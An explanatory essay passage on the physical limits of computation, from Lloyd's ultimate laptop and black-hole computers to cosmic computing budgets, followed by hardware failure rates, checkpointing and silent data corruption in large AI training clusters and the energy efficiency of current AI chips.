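Even at the permitted error rate, the laptop would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need the same power as input. It would use energy equivalent to its own mass every 0.2 nanoseconds. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

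He also confirmed the limit without considering heat. Information cannot leave faster than light, so at best all 2.1 × 10^31 bits leave in the time light takes to travel from the centre to the surface. That allows about 2 errors per 10^10 operations. The limit is stricter for larger machines of the same density and temperature, because the number of operations grows with volume, while the number of errors that can escape grows only with surface area. A machine ten times as wide is limited to a tenth as many errors per operation.

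Von Neumann proved that redundancy can make a machine of any size reliable once its parts are good enough, but his theorems don't account for heat. An outvoted wrong bit still has to be erased, which releases heat, and the extra gates make errors of their own. If the laptop's gates erred three times in a thousand operations, like the two-qubit operations on Willow, its surface could shed the heat from correcting errors fast enough for only 2.4 × 10^43 operations per second, about one 20-millionth of the maximum.

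Cooler machines can remove even fewer errors per second. A one-litre cube at room temperature, radiating into cold space, gives off 28 watts, enough to remove 10^22 errors per second. At that rate, Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer would have to make fewer than one error in 10^18 operations. Coolant would help, but it would also have to pass through the surface.

### Squeezing the laptop into a black hole

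In the one-litre laptop, each bit flips more than eight billion times while a signal crosses from one side to the other. Distant parts must work almost independently, which suits only some calculations. Compressing the machine shortens the delay, until the machine becomes a black hole. For one kilogram, the black hole's radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 metre, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's.

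| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Time between flips of a bit | 3.9 × 10^-20 s | 7.1 × 10^-35 s |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3.3 × 10^-10 s | 1.6 × 10^-35 s |

Compressing the one-kilogram computer into a black hole doesn't change its total speed, because its energy stays the same. Its memory shrinks to about 4,800 terabytes, which would fit on 200 large hard disks and equals the Bekenstein bound for the hole's radius. Since the same number of operations is spread over fewer bits, each bit flips much more often. A signal can still travel around the hole between flips, so every bit can influence every other at each step. Lloyd calls this fully serial computation.

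Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes radiate and so lose mass, and that smaller ones lose it faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for at most 10^32 operations.

The argument about the black hole is much more speculative than the one about the laptop. Someone would program the hole by choosing the matter that forms it, then read the answer from its radiation. That works only if the information comes out again and the matter can be prepared precisely enough. Answering both questions requires a theory of quantum gravity, which does not exist yet. Ng, in *Quantum Foam and Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, points out that nobody can directly check the black hole lifetime Hawking predicted unless very small black holes exist. A hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^66 years to evaporate.

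Ng also explains why a black hole holds the most information that can fit in a given space. If just enough matter falls on a system that isn't yet a black hole, the system becomes a black hole of the same size. Entropy cannot decrease in the process, so the original system had no more entropy than the black hole. By this rule, a litre could hold 7 × 10^67 bits, but only if it contained about seven times the mass of the Earth.

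### Gravity and the single processor

*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) uses gravity to replace Bremermann's limit per gram with the serial limit of about 10^43 operations per second, which is the same for every mass. More mass provides more energy, but it also makes the smallest possible processor larger, so signals take longer to cross it.

Gorelik's motive was that he thought one operation in a gram of matter would last 10^-47 second, which is shorter than the Planck time of about 10^-43 second. Physicists don't expect their present theories to work at shorter times than that. But Bremermann's total includes operations that happen in parallel, so no single operation has to be that short. Lloyd's black hole, for example, performs far more than 10^43 operations per second in total, but each of its bits flips only about 10^34 times per second.

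### The universe up to now

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd repeated the calculation for everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. He took this distance to be ct, with t about 10^10 years, and used a density of 10^-27 kilogram per cubic metre. The energy in a volume of c³t³ is then about 8 × 10^67 joules. Dividing by ħ gives about 7 × 10^101 operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe gives 2 × 10^119 operations in total. Lloyd rounded this to 10^120, since he ignored factors of ten or so throughout.

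To estimate the universe's memory, Lloyd again assumed that all the matter is turned into radiation, which gives about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, and the rule about surface area applies to the whole universe, the memory rises to 10^120 bits. A similar calculation in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information* gives 10^122. Lloyd warns that the gravitational figures are provisional without a quantum theory of gravity.

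He interprets the totals as the most that any computer could have done since the Big Bang, as the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, and, more controversially, as the number of operations the universe has actually performed, if it is itself a computer. As with the laptop, the count assumes that an operation is a change to a distinguishable state, but Jordan's design shows that this is not the only way to compute.

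Lloyd's 10^120 is well above Ashby's ceiling of 10^100 for everything material, but even large increases in computation extend exhaustive search only slightly. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could try every setting of about 309 switches, at one bit per setting. The whole observable universe, computing since the Big Bang at one operation per setting, could do the same for about 398.

### Computing in a cooling universe

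Totals for the past don't limit what a computer could do in the future. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe gets colder as it expands. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that intelligent life could use this cooling to think forever on a finite supply of energy.

Dyson assumed that a creature's experience depends on its structure and not its material. A copy of the creature at half the temperature would then live at half the speed and notice no difference. It would use a quarter of the power, because each thought would take half the energy and twice as long. But the heat a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat this creature produces falls only with the square, so below some temperature it could no longer cool itself. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate for longer and longer periods, continuing to radiate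 heat while it sleeps.

If the temperature and the fraction of time awake both fall as 1/√t, each tenfold increase in the age of the universe adds the same amount of experience, so the total has no limit. The energy used during each tenfold increase is about a third of that used during the previous one, so the total energy is finite.

Krauss and Starkman disagreed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. One of their objections is that a sleeper needs an alarm clock, and a clock made from a finite number of parts eventually fails. Redundancy can postpone the failure enormously, but not forever. They also doubted that reversible computation would help, because a finite memory fills up, and a creature that keeps having new experiences has to erase old ones. If it never erases anything, it can only repeat the same finite set of states.

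*Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* supports the position of Krauss and Starkman. In Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson replied that they were right if life is digital and he was right if it is analog. Nobody knows which, and Krauss and Starkman also accepted that consciousness might not be computation.

The accelerating expansion of the universe, discovered in 1998, is a bigger problem for Dyson's scheme. If the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, nothing beyond a certain horizon can ever reach an observer. Theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer would have to use energy on refrigeration to run any colder than that, so erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy and a finite supply eventually runs out. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites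 Dyson for the point that his own scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing the expansion of the universe leaves possible. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and send it back. The machines can't reach matter more than halfway to the horizon, and the expansion weakens the returning radiation. Krauss and Starkman estimated that the machines could collect 3.5 × 10^67 joules, 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon. At the temperature of the horizon, this is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

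Reaching that number requires waiting roughly a trillion years for the universe to cool to the temperature of the horizon. At today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the same energy would erase only about 10^90 bits. Krauss and Starkman also concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, the time it takes to get from one bit to 10^120 by doubling every 18 months.

Their total assumes that all matter is converted to energy, as Lloyd's laptop does. It also depends on dark energy, the usual name for whatever causes the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that dark energy may change over time. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported hints that it is weakening, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy faded away completely, there would be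 no minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman argued in their earlier paper that a civilization could still collect only a finite amount of energy, however the universe expands.

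## Hardware failures in large AI training runs

The computer that Wallmark and Marcus imagined in 1962 had 100,000 components and failed once a month. The computers that train today's largest AI models have so many more parts that a part fails every few hours.

Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). The run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Each GPU has 80 billion transistors, for a total of 1.3 × 10^15. Even if transistors had caused every stop, each transistor would have had a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 460 billion years.

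A training run lasts for weeks or months, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can restart after a failure. Larger clusters fail more often, and a large enough cluster could spend most of its time recovering.

### Why one chip can stop the run

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps. In each step, every GPU uses its own share of the text to calculate how the parameters should change. The GPUs then add up their results, make the same update and begin the next step. A large model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so groups of GPUs also split each copy of the model between them.

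In synchronous training, no GPU can start the next step until all the others have finished the current one. If one fails, the rest usually can't continue, because the failed GPU held part of the model and because the standard communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start. The operators' software has to find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect all the GPUs and load the latest checkpoint. The cluster then repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint.

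### Measured failure rates

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta planned 47 of them, for maintenance and similar reasons. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

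By the series formula, each GPU and its share of the other equipment had an MTBF of about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Other clusters were much less reliable. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), training of Meta's earlier OPT model was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 GPUs, or about once every 8,000 GPU-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs, which is also about 8,000 GPU-hours.

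Meta has since published data from a larger run, with about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per day for every 1,000 servers. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, or one every two and a half hours for the whole job. GPU memory was now the most common cause, accounting for 155 of 678 interruptions. Interruptions from faulty GPU computation had fallen to 50, because Meta had fixed specific faults and removed faulty GPUs. Useful training took up 95 to 97 percent of the time.

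Google, which trains on its own TPU chips, reports similar shares. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 97 percent for the first Gemini model and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained at a larger scale, on several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, achieved 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

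### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose a save takes a time δ, the whole cluster has an MTBF of M, and the software saves after every τ seconds of training. For each second of useful training, the cluster spends δ/τ seconds on saving. A failure comes once every M seconds and destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another τ/2M. The extra time is therefore

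δ/τ + τ/2M.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −δ/τ² + 1/2M, is zero, which gives

τ = √(2δM).

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the extra time is √(2δ/M) times the useful time. John Young published the rule in 1974, when computers ran one job for hours and saved it on tape or disk.

At 50,000 GPU-hours per failure, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs has an MTBF of about three hours, and a cluster of one million has an MTBF of three minutes. Each failure also costs a restart time R, which adds R/M whatever the interval between saves. With a restart of five minutes, the results are:

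| GPUs | Time per save | Best interval | Extra time for saving and repeated work | Extra time for restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 s | 2.5 min | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 16,384 | 10 s | 7.8 min | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 s | 19 s | 11% | 167% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 s | 1 min | 33% | 167% |

Checkpoint overhead grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, but restart overhead grows in direct proportion to the number. At a million GPUs, even with one-second saves, the run would take nearly three times as long as it would without failures. It would actually take even longer, because another failure can interrupt a restart. If failures come every three minutes on average, a five-minute restart has only a 19 percent chance of finishing before the next one. For restarts to add only 5 percent to the run time, the cluster would have to restart in nine seconds.

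### Epoch AI's case that failures will not limit scaling

In *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024, Alexander Erben and Ege Erdil calculated how large a cluster would have to be for the average time between failures to equal the time it takes to save one checkpoint. They estimated that saving Llama 3 to storage took 2.5 seconds. With that save time and the failure rate from Meta's run, the cluster would need about 70 million GPUs.

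Saving to other GPUs' memory is faster than saving to storage. If each GPU sends four copies of its 4 gigabytes of data to others at 50 gigabytes per second, the save takes 0.32 seconds, and the limit rises to about 560 million GPUs. Companies would use larger clusters to train larger models, which take longer to save, but these clusters would also have more network capacity. Epoch AI accounted for both effects and calculated limits of 94 billion GPUs or more.

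Google had already kept copies of the model state in memory when training its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that this raised the share of time the largest job spent on useful work from 85 to 97 percent. The method uses extra memory and network traffic, and the copies are lost if all the machines holding them fail at once.

Epoch AI gives a formula for the risk that a training run loses both copies of some piece of the model. Its example is a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, with a server failure rate of one per 8,000 hours. If the cluster replaces a lost copy within ten seconds, the formula implies that this would happen in one run in 32,000. (The post prints one in 533, apparently because of an error by a factor of 60.) If replacement takes five minutes, the risk rises to about one run in 1,100. With a million GPUs and the same five-minute replacement time, the loss would happen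 about once per run, and keeping a third copy would reduce the risk to one run in 150,000. All these figures assume independent failures, so they don't cover a power cut that stops a whole rack. The post therefore also recommends keeping slower backups in separate storage.

Replacing failed machines quickly also requires spares. A cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers would lose about 20 servers an hour. If each repair takes a day, the operator needs about 480 spare servers, or 0.4 percent of the total. Small clusters need a larger share of spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run that kept four spare servers for 60 working ones.

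Google's Ironwood machine has 9,216 TPUs in blocks of 64. When it runs four jobs of 2,048 TPUs each, 16 blocks, or 11 percent of the machine, are left as spares. Jouppi and colleagues explain that optical switches connect a spare block in place of a broken one. Without spares, a job of 2,048 TPUs would need all 512 of its host computers to be working. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time, all 512 work at once only 60 percent of the time. Spare equipment can do less urgent work until it is needed, which lowers the cost.

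Saving checkpoints will not make large training runs impossible, but it could significantly slow even much smaller ones. Checkpoints and the work repeated after failures add 10 percent to training time at 360,000 GPUs if each save takes 2.5 seconds, or at 2.8 million GPUs if each save takes 0.32 seconds.

Leaving out the restart time matters more. Epoch AI estimates that recovery takes about five minutes but doesn't include this in its limits. At 600,000 GPUs, restarts of that length would take as much time as the training itself. The assumed failure rate also comes from a single, well-run cluster. At a higher rate of one failure per 8,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes instead of every half hour. Network links fail too, and *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, a job with 100,000 GPUs would have its first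 link failure within half an hour.

### Restarting part of a cluster

Salpekar and colleagues timed restarts on up to 98,000 GPUs. Connecting the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step. Even with spare GPUs ready, a restart took up to ten minutes. They estimated the time between failures at 18 minutes, so a ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 percent.

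The 18-minute figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's own data from 32,000 GPUs, which imply a failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, a ten-minute restart would leave 80 percent of the time for training. Whichever figure is right, restarts get slower as failures become more frequent, while Epoch AI's argument depends on restarts getting faster.

Meta restarts only part of the cluster after a failure. The 98,000 GPUs form 12 groups of 8,192, and each group trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the group loads the current state of the model from one of the others while they train the next step. It contributes zero to that step's update and receives the total from the others, so all 12 groups end the step with the same parameters.

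By Meta's calculation, the whole cluster stops for about three of the ten minutes that a repair takes and runs with 11 groups for the other seven. Useful training in every 18 minutes is then

8 + 7 × 11/12 = 14.4 minutes,

or 80 percent. However, the three-minute figure assumes two repairs to the software that Meta had not yet tested at this scale. In the actual test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when the group dropped out and for another 100 seconds when it returned. With those times, the useful share is about 72 percent.

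The method needs extra memory because every group needs a complete copy of the model. Using more, smaller groups would reduce the computing power lost per failure but require more copies, so Meta uses 10 to 20 groups and moves some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory. The amount of data per step also varies when groups drop out. In experiments with 256 GPUs, this caused small fluctuations during training but made no clear difference to the final models. Meta could run only one short test at full size.

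Google uses a similar method and reports shorter stops. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure stops training for tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training then continues at about 97 percent of normal speed during the repair. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to adjusting to failures, and the other half to rare cases where the method failed.

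These results support Epoch AI's conclusion for clusters of around 100,000 GPUs, if a failure no longer forces the whole cluster to restart. A cluster of a million GPUs would need further improvement because, with a failure every three minutes, stopping for 30 seconds after each one would add 17 percent to the training time, and stopping for three minutes would double it.

*SPARe* (2026) simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs in which several groups hold the same data, so if one group fails, the others can do its share of the work. Combining this method with checkpoints improved training time by 40 to 50 percent over methods that used checkpoints alone or with full copies. So far, this result comes only from simulation. Companies measure their own methods on different clusters, and *FailBench* (2026) found no earlier study that compared the main methods on the same hardware.

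### Chips that return wrong answers

All these remedies depend on detecting the failure, but sometimes a chip returns a wrong result and keeps running. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect the memory, but they generally don't check the circuits that do arithmetic.

Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021 with studies of the ordinary processors in their data centres. Google found a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. One core made matching errors when it encrypted and decrypted data, so the errors cancelled out in its own tests, but every other machine decrypted the data to gibberish. Meta traced missing files to a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) puts the rate in Meta's fleet at about one fault per thousand devices.

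Such errors cause a small share of the known interruptions in AI training. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to them, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a monitoring system that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, 16,384 GPUs would have an incident every five days and a million GPUs every two hours. The true rates are probably higher because these counts exclude undetected errors.

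A small numerical error often acts like the random variation that training tolerates, but a large one can spread through the whole model within one training step. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical faults to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days.

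Corruption can also leave the loss nearly unchanged. The loss is the usual measure of training progress and shows how badly the model predicts the training text. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss stayed similar on faulty machines although the parameters drifted towards a different solution. It is difficult to tell from the loss alone whether the resulting model is worse.

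In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two, stayed normal in the next two, then jumped again in several later runs at different steps. A programming error would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

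Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of these GPUs, because many defects appear only with particular data. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40 percent appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradual wear, so the simple reliability model, which assumes a constant failure rate, does not describe these defects well. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time.

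ByteDance's system finds a faulty GPU by repeating the suspect calculation exactly. It divides the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. Their results should match bit for bit, so the first difference shows which part of the model the faulty GPU is running. Engineers remove the machines running that part, and training resumes within an hour while a finer comparison identifies the GPU. The check slows training by 3 percent while it runs, and ByteDance has used the system to resolve 40 incidents.

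Other systems check for errors continuously. The one described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* slows training by 0.86 percent. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a different detector by inserting errors into two small models. It caught 71 percent of the errors in one model and 63 percent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps. It did better when an error affected more numbers. In the first model, it caught 86 percent of errors affecting 100,000 numbers and 43 percent of those affecting ten.

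A training run may be able to recover from detected silent data corruption without going back to a checkpoint. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating the latest training step removed most of the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The most thorough check is to do every operation twice. A mismatch reveals an error, and the machine can then repeat the step, though two copies can't correct it by majority vote as von Neumann's three could. Park, Kim and colleagues' *SpareTrain* reduced the extra time to 3–14 percent on up to 32 GPUs, partly by using calculations that training already repeats to save memory. A defective circuit could still give the same wrong answer both times. Google's Ironwood chips avoid this in one of their arithmetic units by repeating a random sample of operations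 on an otherwise idle neighbouring circuit. Jouppi and colleagues report that this does not slow the chip and has found defective chips that passed every other test.

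## How far present AI is from each limit

Hardware failures slow large AI clusters but don't stop them. Most physical limits are much further away. The leading AI chip of 2026 uses about 45,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires. Bremermann's limit allows about 10^32 times as much processing per kilogram as the chip does.

These comparisons need a common unit, because engineers rate AI chips by arithmetic operations, while the limits apply to bits.

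### Converting arithmetic into bits

The usual measure is the floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The fewer bits each number has, the less work the operation takes. According to Nvidia, its Rubin GPU performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers. A 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of these GPUs, so each one uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment. At that power, the GPU performs 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule.

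*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many transistors switch during one operation. Nearly all present chips use CMOS circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Control logic and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of this range is 300. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as many switches, or 4,800.

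If each switch counts as one bit operation, a 16-bit operation takes about 4,800 bit operations, give or take a factor of ten. Logic alone requires erasing only about 16 bits, because the operation replaces two 16-bit numbers with one 16-bit result.

### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can do, given the right software, since nobody can count a brain's operations directly. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

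The range comes from counting signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. If each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Some neuroscientists think this is too low. Konrad Kording argued for basing the cost of learning on ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane, which outnumber synapses. Eric Jonas was not convinced by any argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can hold. Estimates for the retina also differ widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the whole retina at 10^9 calculations per second. A more recent neural network that predicts the output of retinal cells needs about 2 × 10^9 calculations per second per cell when about ten cells share it. At that rate, the retina's million output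 cells would need 2 × 10^15, although sharing the network among more cells would reduce this.

Carlsmith found the arguments for lower estimates of the computation needed to match the brain stronger. Neurons are noisy, so large groups of them may represent a single quantity, which a digital computer could store once. Counting parts can also produce an overestimate. An Nvidia V100 chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200,000 times its actual speed.

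### The comparison

For a gigawatt-class data centre, the table uses the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. The site ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power equals that of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 16-bit operations per second.

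| | 16-bit operations per second | Bit operations per second | Bit operations per joule | Bit operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^15 | 10^18 |
| New Carlisle | 7 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Human brain, central estimate | 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K | – | – | 3.5 × 10^20 | – |
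| Speed limit, one-electronvolt switches | – | 10^15 per switch | – | 10^40 |
| Bremermann's limit | – | – | – | 1.4 × 10^50 |

The last column assumes 20 kilograms of rack equipment for each Rubin GPU or H100 equivalent and excludes buildings. The brain weighs 1.5 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. The brain's row gives the computing power of a machine that could replace it, and each number could be 100 times higher or lower. The figure of 10^40 is Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit per atom.

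At the central estimate, the brain is about 30 times as energy-efficient as a Rubin GPU, but at the low end of Carlsmith's range, the GPU is already more efficient. The difference costs little, since 2.5 kilowatts costs 25 cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

At Landauer's limit of 2.9 × 10^-21 joule per bit at 300 kelvin, one gigawatt pays for

10^9 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^29 erasures per second,

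about 100,000 times as many bit operations as New Carlisle performs.

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 4,800 bit operations each, that is 2.4 × 10^30 bit operations. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could have done 4 × 10^62 such runs within its 10^93 bits, and one gram of matter at his limit would finish one in less than 2 × 10^-17 second. At Landauer's limit, the run would use 1,900 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $190. On H100 chips at their rated efficiency, it uses about 100 million kilowatt-hours, worth $10 million.

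### Heat and wires

Heat limits the speed of present chips long before quantum theory does. An H100 releases 700 watts from 8.1 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Its clock runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about 500,000 times slower than the quantum speed limit for a one-electronvolt switch. If the chip ran 100 times faster with the same energy per switch, it would release 8,600 watts per square centimetre, more than the surface of the Sun, and would still be 5,000 times slower than that limit.

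Much of the heat comes from wires. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage. An H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At 0.7 volt, this takes about 2 × 10^-17 joule, some 8,000 times Landauer's limit. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire (the charge it takes up per volt) stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, so making transistors smaller reduces this energy only if it also shortens the wires or allows a lower voltage.

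Moving data over longer distances costs much more than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues list these typical energies, in trillionths of a joule:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Moving 16 bits across a chip | 10 |
| Fetching 16 bits from separate memory chips | 80 |

Fetching a number thus takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once, so a chip has to reuse each number many times. Memory speed also requires reuse. A Rubin GPU can fetch about 10^13 16-bit numbers per second from memory, so it has to use each one more than 400 times to stay busy. Training allows this because the GPU applies the same parameters to many pieces of text at once. When a model answers a single user, the GPU uses each parameter it fetches only about once per word, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

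### How much efficiency ordinary chips have left

Ho and colleagues calculated how far CMOS chips could improve if engineers optimized them for energy alone. They assumed that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joule, ten to several hundred times Landauer's limit. They also allowed for shorter wires, better insulation and a wire voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volt. Voltages down to 0.036 volt are theoretically possible, but a transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. They expected the energy needed to correct the resulting errors to cancel the savings.

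"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency, based on many random draws from the ranges of its uncertain inputs. For 16-bit numbers the limit is 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. GPUs have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take 21 years.

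By the same estimate, the efficiency of the more recent Rubin GPU could still improve about 180-fold for 16-bit numbers and 340-fold for 4-bit numbers. These figures include the GPU's share of the energy used for cooling and networking, so the chip itself is somewhat closer to the limit. The gap is larger at 4 bits because the GPU is only about nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, rather than the 16 times expected from the square rule.

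The estimate applies only to chips that dissipate the energy used in every switching operation. Reversible circuits, which recover most of that energy, could in principle do better, and so could machines that carry data as light or calculate inside the memory. Ho and colleagues left these out because they would require abandoning current methods of building chips.

### Signals take time to arrive

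Light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100's clock. Signals in a chip's wires are much slower, and Markov points out that they can no longer cross a chip in one cycle. He adds that 50 to 80 percent of the gates in fast chips are repeaters, which only pass signals along long wires.

Markov considers delay a tighter limit than energy, and cites a bound that David Fisher published in 1988. Suppose a calculation takes T steps on one processor, and a designer spreads it over as many small processors as needed. During t steps, a signal can reach the final answer only from processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat surface there are about t² of them, and each can do at most t steps of work. The total is t³, so the calculation needs at least about

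t = T^(1/3)

steps, or T^(1/4) if the processors fill a three-dimensional block. A calculation of 10^12 steps would need at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block, however many processors it had.

For a whole training run, even this bound is loose. With T = 5 × 10^26, a flat machine needs about 8 × 10^8 steps, which take less than a second at one step per nanosecond. The structure of training is a tighter restriction, because each update of the model has to wait for the previous one, and within an update, data must pass through the model's layers in order. Adding chips leaves each chip less to do per update, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. Operators can process more text per update instead, but beyond some point the extra text improves the update very little.

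In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled how data movement limits three-month training runs. In their model, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 operations, 20 times the size of Grok 4's run. Runs above about 10^31 operations, 20,000 times the size of Grok 4's, are infeasible. Processing more text per update, or using models with fewer and wider layers, might permit much larger runs.

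### Electricity for the next few years

The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. With cooling and other overhead, they need 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 35. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the largest site would then need about 17 gigawatts, more than all 99 sites now have for computing equipment.

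Companies have also increased the computing used in training by running it for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Beyond some point, extending a run makes little sense because one that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI therefore expects that growth could slow after 2027, unless companies compensate by using more chips or linking more sites.

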